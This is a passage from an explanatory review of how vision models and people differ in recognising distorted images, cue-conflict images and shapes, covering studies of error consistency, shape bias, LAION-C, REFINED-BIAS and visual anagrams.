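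On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more robust than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be, which would produce some of both patterns. Where people are more accurate, a better model moves closer to their accuracy, so its highest possible κ rises. Where models are more accurate, further improvement moves them away from people and lowers the highest possible κ. On sketches, a few models trained on large datasets agreed more with people than with standard networks. This is the most encouraging result, but it has the same problem, because those models were also closer to people in accuracy.

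Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to work in a particular collection of photographs. They found that two different designs trained on the same data tended to make more similar errors than two copies of one design trained on different data. If they are right, changing the architecture has little effect on a network's mistakes as long as the training photographs stay the same.

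### Distortions that are rare on the web

Training sets of web images already contain plenty of noise and blur. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many models, and easily found examples of the distortions used in ImageNet-C, an older benchmark. So the models that did well in 2021 might have been in the same position as the specialist networks of 2018, which beat people only on the distortions they had been trained on.

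Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web, each at five strengths. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, their images were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers, again choosing among 16 categories. The researchers tested 58 vision models, plus the VLMs GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths:

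| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of similar colour replace the tiles of the image | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched: strips of the image shift sideways and the colours separate | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become alternately lighter and darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
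| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

The best model beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. It nearly matched the best person on glitched images and did worse on mosaics. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2% across the six distortions and GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, both between the average person (47.0%) and the best person (55.2%). These two VLMs date from 2024, so their scores don't describe current VLMs. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, so the old kind of network still fails as it did in 2018.

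The comparison favors the models because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only about six people for each distortion. That could easily account for the narrow lead on vertical lines, but not for the differences of 18 to 41 points in the last three rows. People also saw each image for 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 200 milliseconds.

The models' lead on stickers may not mean that they recognise hidden objects better. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models answer from what remains of the background. If a model answers "boat" because water is visible between the stickers, the answer is little evidence about its concept of a boat. The VLMs had a different problem with these images, as their wrong answers typically named something on the stickers. GPT-4o similarly called a mosaic of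 a fruit a butterfly because some of the tiles showed butterflies.

The images also contain information that people don't seem to use. Training a large vision transformer on the new distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, far above the best person's score.

Error consistency (κ) between models and people reached only about 0.4, much as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have improved without becoming more human-like, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Only one person judged each image, so the scores can't be compared with the consistency between two people. Differences in accuracy also severely limit κ on some distortions. With the accuracies in the table, κ between the best model and an average person could be at most 0.03 on the luminance checkerboard, even if the model failed only on images that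 the person also failed on. The accuracies are better evidence of a difference, since some distortions that greatly reduce people's accuracy hardly reduce the model's.

### Measuring distortion by its effect on people

A blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 5% have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues had to build a scale before they could sort distortions by their difficulty for people. They first convert accuracy, a, to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), because scores on clear images crowd together near 100% and the logit spreads them out. Then they compute an effect size known as Glass's Δ:

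Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of the undistorted logits)

On undistorted images, people's mean logit was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people get 70% right on a set of blurred images, the logit is 0.85, so Δ = (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Pure guessing would give about −17. These numbers are very large for effect sizes because people hardly differ on undistorted images. Always dividing by the standard deviation on undistorted images keeps the unit the same for every condition, including those on which people differ widely.

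A statistical clustering method then sorted the 65 conditions, all from the 2021 benchmark, into four regimes. The hardest regime contained exactly the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance.

| Regime | People's accuracy | Models whose errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as on clear images | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Contrastive encoders and CNNs, ahead of ViTs |
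| Far | Much lower, but above chance | Contrastive encoders and ViTs, ahead of CNNs |
| Extreme | At chance | Left out |

The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and ViTs, but its abstract and statistical tests support the order shown here. Its "vision-language models" are eight versions of CLIP and one related model, BLIP, so the ranking doesn't cover chat models such as GPT-4o. The ViT group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network, but one model out of nine is unlikely to have decided the result.

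People's mix of wrong answers was more alike across different distortions of similar difficulty than across mild and severe versions of the same distortion. Xu and colleagues think moderate distortions create "false leads", which draw several people to the same wrong answer. Under severe distortion, the errors depend more on the individual viewer.

The families' results also varied with the distortion. Under severe blur and severe noise, CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, while the contrastive encoders did exceptionally well on blur. ViTs had their clearest advantage on eidolons. Xu and colleagues suggest that ViTs depend less on fine texture and can use the coarse information that remains after distortion.

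Even when images are matched for human difficulty, models can still differ from people in accuracy, which limits how high κ can go. The results in the far regime therefore partly repeat the finding that CNNs lose accuracy sooner. The contrastive encoders' lead also doesn't show that language helps, because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images or more, while the CNNs and most of the ViTs learned from ImageNet. The 2021 results show how much training data matters, so a fair test would need models trained on the same images with and without captions.

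### Confusions that run one way

People judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Confusions between categories can be lopsided in the same way, and the networks that called everything a bottle are an extreme case. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured this in the answers from the 2018 experiments. Sixteen categories make 120 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared how often an observer mistakes the first category for the second with how often the reverse happens. They then computed two numbers:

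- Breadth is the share of pairs in which the two rates differ at all.
- Strength is the average difference in those pairs. If an observer calls 6% of cats dogs and 2% of dogs cats, the difference for that pair is 0.04.

People's confusions leaned slightly one way in most pairs (breadth 0.712, strength 0.042), while networks' confusions leaned in fewer pairs but more than three times as strongly (breadth 0.535, strength 0.141). The networks' most common wrong answer also changed more from one distortion to another than people's did, much as Geirhos and colleagues had seen with bottles and dogs.

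Training on noise did not produce the human pattern. It lowered the strength to between 0.025 and 0.030, below people's, but breadth stayed between 0.50 and 0.58. Models with high error consistency do not necessarily have this pattern either. In an analysis that pooled the strengths of each distortion, a group of models that rank among the most human-like by κ in the 2021 benchmark, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people.

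Breadth is the weaker of the two measures. It counts any difference, so someone who guessed at random would show small differences in most pairs without any real tendency to confuse cats with dogs. It also depends on the number of errors, and the noise-trained networks were more accurate than people, so they had fewer errors to spread over the 120 pairs.

The evidence that networks concentrate their errors is stronger. Strength ranged from 0.024 to 0.043 across people and from 0.121 to 0.154 across the standard CNNs and the less successful distortion-trained networks. After Caglar and colleagues corrected for the number of errors, networks also made more of their errors in a single category than people did.

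### Inferring the cost of each error

In a companion paper, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, use the confusions to estimate how an observer trades accuracy against information. Their method comes from rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some of the original. "Distortion" in that theory means the cost of errors, and has nothing to do with blur or noise. The method has four steps:

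1. For one observer and one condition, count how often each category receives each answer.
2. Infer a cost for every possible confusion, so that an efficient observer with those costs would make roughly the same errors. The chance that this observer answers y to an image of x is proportional to p(y) × exp(−λ × cost(x, y)), where p(y) is how often it gives the answer y overall.
3. Vary λ, the weight that the observer puts on avoiding costly errors. If λ is zero, the answers ignore the image and carry no information about it. If λ is very high, nearly all answers are correct and carry 4 bits, which is enough to pick one of 16 equally common categories.
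4. Plot the information in the answers against the average cost of the errors. Three numbers summarise the curve: its typical slope, how much the slope varies (called curvature), and the area under it.

Both papers write curvature as κ, but this κ is unrelated to error consistency. A curve with a gentle, even slope is supposed to describe an observer that gets worse gradually as it has less information, while a steep, uneven curve describes one whose performance stays steady for a while and then drops sharply.

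Caglar and colleagues fitted these curves to the human answers from 2018 and 2021 and to 18 models. Most model families had steeper and more uneven curves than people, even after a correction for accuracy. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its slope and curvature did. Vision transformers were the only family whose curvature was indistinguishable from people's.

One group of networks trained on distorted images moved closer to people in slope and curvature but was less accurate than people. Networks trained on a single distortion or a mixture of noises were more accurate than people and matched them in slope, but their curvature fell below the human level. No model or training method matched people in both curvature and area.

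It is less clear how these numbers relate to perception. The researchers never observe the costs, and different sets of costs can fit the same confusions. In 15 networks, the inferred costs correlated with distances between categories in the second-to-last layer, as they should if they reflect what the network represents. But the median correlation was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. High curvature went with a sudden loss of accuracy under noise but a more gradual loss under other manipulations, so it isn't a general measure of brittleness. The area under the curve is more promising, because models with a larger area lost accuracy more smoothly, and the area was related to the networks' internal representations even after correcting for accuracy.

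The evidence linking lopsided confusions to the shape of these curves comes mainly from simulations. When Caglar and colleagues simulated observers with equal accuracy, many weak one-way confusions increased the area and a few strong ones reduced it. In the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of the relationship. Nobody has collected comparable human answers for more than 16 categories, so it is unknown whether people's confusions would stay as widely spread if the choices included similar categories such as dogs and wolves.

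## Cue-conflict images: shape against texture

Blur and noise weaken several cues at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which cue the observer was using. Cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, test this more directly, because the answer shows whether the observer followed the shape or the texture.

### Making the images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the standard set of cue-conflict images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another and needs a CNN already trained to recognise objects. The strength of each filter's response in the CNN varies across the image, and style transfer uses these responses in two ways.

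- Content: the responses at a deep layer, taken position by position, record roughly what is where. The new image has to reproduce the responses to the cat photograph.
- Texture: for every pair of filters i and j, the program multiplies their responses F at each position p and adds up the products, G(i, j) = Σ F(i, p) × F(j, p). The table of these sums, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where. The new image has to reproduce the Gram matrix of the elephant skin.

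The program adjusts the pixels until the new image roughly meets both requirements.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of the usual 16 categories. The textures came from 48 photographs, three per category, which for animals were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so their textures were photographs of many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. Otherwise, a network that didn't answer "elephant" for an image with elephant skin might have failed to recognise that piece of skin.

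They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 with a real conflict. The score is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that name neither category, which are common. In one later test, ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of the images, the texture on 48.4%, and neither on about 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

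### The original experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from images, leaving silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these images, but the networks had learned from photographs, so the images may have been too unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture.

Ten people judged the images. They were asked to click on the category they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%. All four networks chose texture more often than shape, with a shape bias of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. So did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

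One reason networks learn textures is that textures are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. BagNets classify an image using only small patches of it, so they can't use an object's overall outline. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a random painting, so that a cat can't be identified by its texture. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network couldn't do well just by getting used to that method. The small-patch BagNet fell to 10.0% accuracy on the restyled photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

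This network also got 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while a network trained only on ordinary photographs got 16.4% on restyled ones. Geirhos and colleagues present this as a sign that shape-based features carry over well, but the network had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which weakens the evidence. The change in shape bias is still convincing, and it means the same architecture can end up with a shape bias or a texture bias.

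### What else moved the figure

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. The large letter and the small ones carry the same amount of information. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the design of these CNNs doesn't prevent them from using shape.

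A good part of the texture bias came from training on random crops. These crops are usual in training and sometimes cover as little as 8% of a photograph's area. A small crop of a cat contains fur but rarely the outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, Hermann and colleagues kept random crops but made them larger, added colour changes, blur and noise, and trained for longer, which brought shape bias to 62.2%. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so the network did use shape more. Its accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 76.6% to 71.1%.

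Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs in the 2021 benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues. Model size may also increase shape bias. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) cites a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters.

Contrastive training on images and captions also raises shape bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a clear effect even when the image encoder is a CNN. Model size doesn't fully explain the effect, since the larger of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images had a lower shape bias (0.54) than the smaller (0.63). The training objective matters as well as the images, because fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet labels moved it back towards texture, while fine-tuning it on ImageNet with the contrastive method did not.

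The bias also changes during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested one CLIP-style model at successive stages of training. Its texture bias was strongest early on, then declined along with its sensitivity to noise. They suspect a common cause, but many things improve during training, so a joint decline in a single model can't establish one.

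### Classifying by generating

The highest scores came from models that nobody had built to classify anything. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The procedure is:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
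2. For each of the 16 categories, let the model remove the noise with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original image.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest weighted average distance.

Parti, a third model that doesn't use diffusion, can directly compute how probable the image is for each prompt. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

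Jaini and colleagues suspected that these scores came from the noise in the training images. Noise hides fine texture before it hides the outline, so a model that learns from noisy images has to rely on the outline. When they added the same kind of noise while training and testing an ordinary ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. The scores had seemed to support theories that human vision is also generative, with the brain inferring what could have caused the image on the retina, but noise is a simpler explanation.

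*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* offers an even simpler explanation. The Imagen classifier shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The researchers shrank the test images in the same way, enlarged them again and gave them to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Without retraining, the model's shape bias rose from 60% to 91%, and with a suitable blur it reached 96%, the human average.

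This does not fully explain every generative classifier's result, since Parti and Stable Diffusion received images of 256 and 512 pixels and still scored above 90%.

 The shrinking accounts well for Imagen and leaves those two open.

Blur may also contribute to people's own shape bias. The eye and the first stages of the visual system transmit coarse detail better than fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. The blur that made OpenCLIP's errors most like people's is close to the filtering in human vision at that exposure. If so, part of the difference between people and networks comes from how much detail gets through and has little to do with their concepts of a cat. The researchers did not test longer exposures.

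### Complaints about the images and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the standard cue-conflict set measures shape bias badly. Its textures contain shapes. For example, a texture made from rows of bottles leaves bottle outlines in the image. Style transfer also separates shape from texture using a CNN's features, and people might separate them differently. The researchers compared how well networks recognised each category in different kinds of image. Recognition of the shapes in cue-conflict images correlated with recognition of line drawings but not of silhouettes, and recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of pure shapes.

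Shape is also easier to recognise than texture in these images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images, and they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was .73 for shape and .29 for texture. The balance between the cues varies from image to image, and in one where elephant skin covers a keyboard, the keyboard is barely visible.

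They object that the formula doesn't account for how often the model recognises anything. A model that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

Finally, they object to the short list of answers, which can change a network's response. If its first choice among all its labels is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a list without rabbits turns its answer into "cat". This hardly affects the best-known result, since ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the short list and 18% to 19% with the full one. People also had only 16 buttons to choose from, so a short list for the network keeps the comparison fair.

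Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, and each image shows only one cue. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, and appear as shuffled patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. A model's score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the model's ranked list of all labels, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5 and one in hundredth place scores 0.01.

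On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it can use both about equally well. The separate scores also show that the shape-bias ratio can rise even when a network uses shape less well. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny perturbations, raised ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images to as much as 74%, but that network's REFINED-BIAS scores were lower than the standard network's, at 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture.

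However, REFINED-BIAS doesn't settle which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, because a network could recognise every hourglass outline and every patch of strawberry and still always follow the texture. The results also depend heavily on the categories. With less distinctive ones, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues also validated the benchmark partly by checking that it matched their expectations about which training methods should increase the use of shape, which is a little circular.

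### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to testing observers with conflicting cues, because an observer may follow a cue that is conspicuous even if they could do without it. They prefer to measure reliance, meaning how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing.

They took 800 photographs from the 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A bilateral filter smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, which reduces texture, and the last version is in greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that observers kept:

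| Observer | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The shuffled images are good evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't use only texture. Their pieces are about 37 pixels wide and still contain plenty of fur, so a network that relied only on fur should still have classified them correctly.

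The 28% and 80% figures are not fully comparable, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, a filter nearly identical to the one used here left 52% of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. The photographs may not be typical either, because a ResNet-50 had classified them all with great confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter, so texture seems to matter more when the categories are finer.

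Burgert and colleagues also make two practical criticisms of the original experiment. Texture fills the background of a cue-conflict image as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. The response icons were also silhouettes, which may have nudged participants towards shape.

### What can be said for the original finding

People and networks leaned in opposite directions on the same images. If the shapes were simply clearer than the textures, or the reverse, both should have leaned the same way. The poor result for textures in Kim and colleagues' survey strengthens this point. People who were trying to name the texture succeeded on 42% of the images. ResNet-50 named it on 48% without any instruction to look for it, and named the shape on only 12%. The textures are therefore recognisable, and the network recognises them more readily than people do.

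Geirhos and colleagues also ran controls that their critics tend to overlook. Ten more people were told to ignore the texture, and they answered almost the same way as people given neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. They chose from the same icons, so this control doesn't rule out that the icons nudged people toward shape, but the effect would have to be very strong to override an explicit instruction.

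In another control, the experimenters filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. Thirty-two people again classified the images by shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker than before, so the textured background probably explains some of it. Geirhos and colleagues warn that these images are harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly.

Burgert and colleagues' own table also shows a difference in the same direction. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%.

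The original finding holds in a narrower form. When shape and texture conflict, standard CNNs trained on ImageNet usually classify by texture, while people nearly always classify by shape. This doesn't show that these networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture alone, or that CNNs must behave this way. But a network that classifies a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant differs from people in which images it classifies as cats, even if it also uses ear shape to recognise ordinary cats.

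### Robustness and human-like errors

Geirhos and colleagues hoped that a shape-based network would also withstand distortion, because rain or noise spoils a surface more than an outline. Their network trained on restyled photographs did beat the standard one on almost all of their laboratory distortions, with blur as the exception. Their results on ImageNet-C, the older benchmark of 15 corruptions, are less favourable. The table combines them with shape-bias figures for the two mixed networks from Kim and colleagues:

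| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 22% | 76.7 |
| Restyled photographs | 81% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 37% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 23% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias was no more robust than the standard one. The most robust network had a moderate shape bias, and the remaining one was more robust than the standard network even though their shape biases were almost the same. The gains seem to come from the variety of the training images. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) supports a similar view. Training on edge maps raised shape bias without consistently improving robustness, which suggests that restyling improves robustness as a form of data augmentation and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

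In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training increased a network's shape bias but made it worse at handling random distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

Shape bias is a poor guide to human-like errors as well. These figures, from Jaini and colleagues and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give accuracy and error consistency (κ) with people over all 17 image sets of the 2021 benchmark:

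| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
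| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Diffusion noise nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias, but its errors became less like people's. CLIP's shape bias changed by 23 points when the experimenters averaged over 80 phrases for each category instead of using one, while κ barely changed. Stable Diffusion follows shape about as often as people do, yet its κ is lower than CLIP's with 80 phrases.

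Blurring is the encouraging case because it raised both the shape bias and κ. It also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which may account for some of the gain in κ. Stronger blur kept raising the shape bias, but beyond a certain point κ began to fall.

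## Local contours, whole arrangement and three-dimensional form

In the cue-conflict experiments, "shape" means roughly everything about an object except its surface. That covers several kinds of information, and a model can match people on one and not on another:

- Local contour is the course of the outline over a short stretch, such as the tip of an ear or the bend of a knee.
- Arrangement, which researchers call configuration, is how the pieces sit relative to one another. A drawing of a cat with its ears on its belly has the right contours in the wrong places.
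- Three-dimensional form is the solid object behind the picture. A mug has a round outline from above and a squarish one from the side, but people see the same mug.

An ordinary silhouette contains both local contour and whole arrangement, so even the VLMs that now do as well as people on silhouettes may use a different mix of the two than people do.

### Local contour

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) describes an early test of VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The researchers gave it 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object. The network ranked the correct shape label first for only five silhouettes and 209th on average. Shape mattered more for artefacts and rigid objects than for animals. After further experiments, the researchers concluded that such networks detect short edge segments but not how the segments fit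 together.

Local contours can be separated from overall shape by treating an outline as a closed curve and breaking it into waves, much as audio software breaks down a sound. Slow waves give the overall proportions, and fast waves add the bumps and notches. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features*, Baker, Wilder and Elder filtered out the fast waves to varying degrees and had 68 people sort the resulting animal silhouettes into nine categories. They report that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than ImageNet-trained networks are, and that the networks favour local features.

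Samet, Kahlon and colleagues, who study the brain's response to shape, use synthetic outlines that match real animals in local curvature but don't depict animals. A network that called one of these outlines a bear would be relying on local contour.

All this fits the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

### The arrangement of parts

In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut animal silhouettes in two horizontally, mirrored the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankensteins" keep nearly all of an animal's local contour but disrupt its overall arrangement. People recognised them less well than intact silhouettes, while the CNNs recognised both about equally well. Elder warned that this difference could be dangerous in real-world applications, according to YFile, the news site of York University, where he works.

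The manipulation is fairly crude. It does nothing to a symmetric shape, such as an animal seen from the front, and it leaves the arrangement within each half intact. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built a stricter test. Their images come in pairs made of the same 16 square tiles. In one order the tiles form a wolf, for example, and in another they form an elephant. A text-to-image diffusion model generates both at once:

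1. The program starts from random noise and has the model predict, with a prompt for a wolf, which noise to remove.
2. It shuffles the tiles into the second order and gets another prediction with a prompt for an elephant.
3. It puts the second prediction back into the original order, adds the two together, and uses the sum to remove a little noise.
4. It repeats this until a clean picture emerges that works in both orders.

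The test has nine animals and 72 pairs of pictures. A model's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. Guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%. Requiring both answers to be correct makes the test strict, because a model that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair. It could be right on half of the pictures and still score zero.

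Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Learned from | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16, rotary position encoding | Labels | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Captions | 77.8% |

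The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Rearranging the tiles creates new edges where they meet, and a model might recognise the animal from those. The BagNets, which use only small patches of each picture, are a check on this. They got at most four of the 72 pairs right, so the new edges reveal little about the animal. A larger set of 1,440 pairs produced almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.99).

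Two kinds of training did well. DINOv2 learns without labels by training one copy of the network, given a small crop, to reproduce the output of another copy given a large part of the image. To do this from a crop of an ear, the network has to learn what ears belong to. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are contrastive image-text encoders like CLIP, trained with captions that usually describe the whole picture. Doshi and colleagues think both methods work because they tie local pieces to the whole. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, did not get the same benefit.

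This explanation is plausible but came after the results. Nobody trained otherwise identical models with and without these objectives, and the caption-trained models again had far more training images. But ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the ViT with 23.6% and the SigLIP model with 77.8% both classify about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly.

The training objective can't be the only factor, either. Rotary embedding, which encodes the positions of patches relative to one another, raised a label-trained ViT's score from 23.6% to 51.4%. So Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) overstate the result when they write, in the abstract of *When Models See Wholes*, that supervised ViTs "fail" the test. Position encoding might matter because, as the same abstract reports, information about where things are survives into the deeper layers of high-scoring models, where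 it can combine with information about what they are.

There is also direct evidence that the good models compare distant parts of the picture. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention inside DINOv2, one layer at a time. The score collapsed when each patch could attend only to patches within two steps of it, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could attend only to patches further away. The label-trained ViT depended much less on long-range attention.

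Training on restyled photographs and adversarial training both raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the anagram score. Maps of what drove the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images still highlighted small fragments. This supports the view that a high shape bias can come from ignoring texture rather than from recognizing whole shapes. The two scores are still related, with a correlation of 0.64 across all 86 models.

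The anagram score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the object over the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. Some of this may only mean that better models are better at many things. The images are also unusual because all the animals are painted in black on grey. However, even low-scoring models often correctly named one picture in a pair, so the style alone doesn't explain their failures.

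### Shading and the solid object

The usual cue-conflict images make it hard to study three-dimensional form. Style transfer leaves traces of the original surface in the image, and filling a silhouette with texture removes all the shading. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* by starting from computer models of solid objects. They took ten objects from each of ten categories, such as elephant, mug and helmet, and rendered each object from 12 directions with 100 textures, making 120,000 images. Each image has one version with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and another with only the outer contour.

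They tested five networks: a ViT, a related transformer called SWIN, and ResNet-50 with three kinds of training. They also tested 125 students, who named the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. The average percentages correct were:

| | Outer contour only | With shading and shadows |
|---|---|---|
| People naming shape | 87 | 92 |
| Networks naming shape | 35 | 46 |
| People naming texture | 56 | 58 |
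| Networks naming texture | 27 | 19 |

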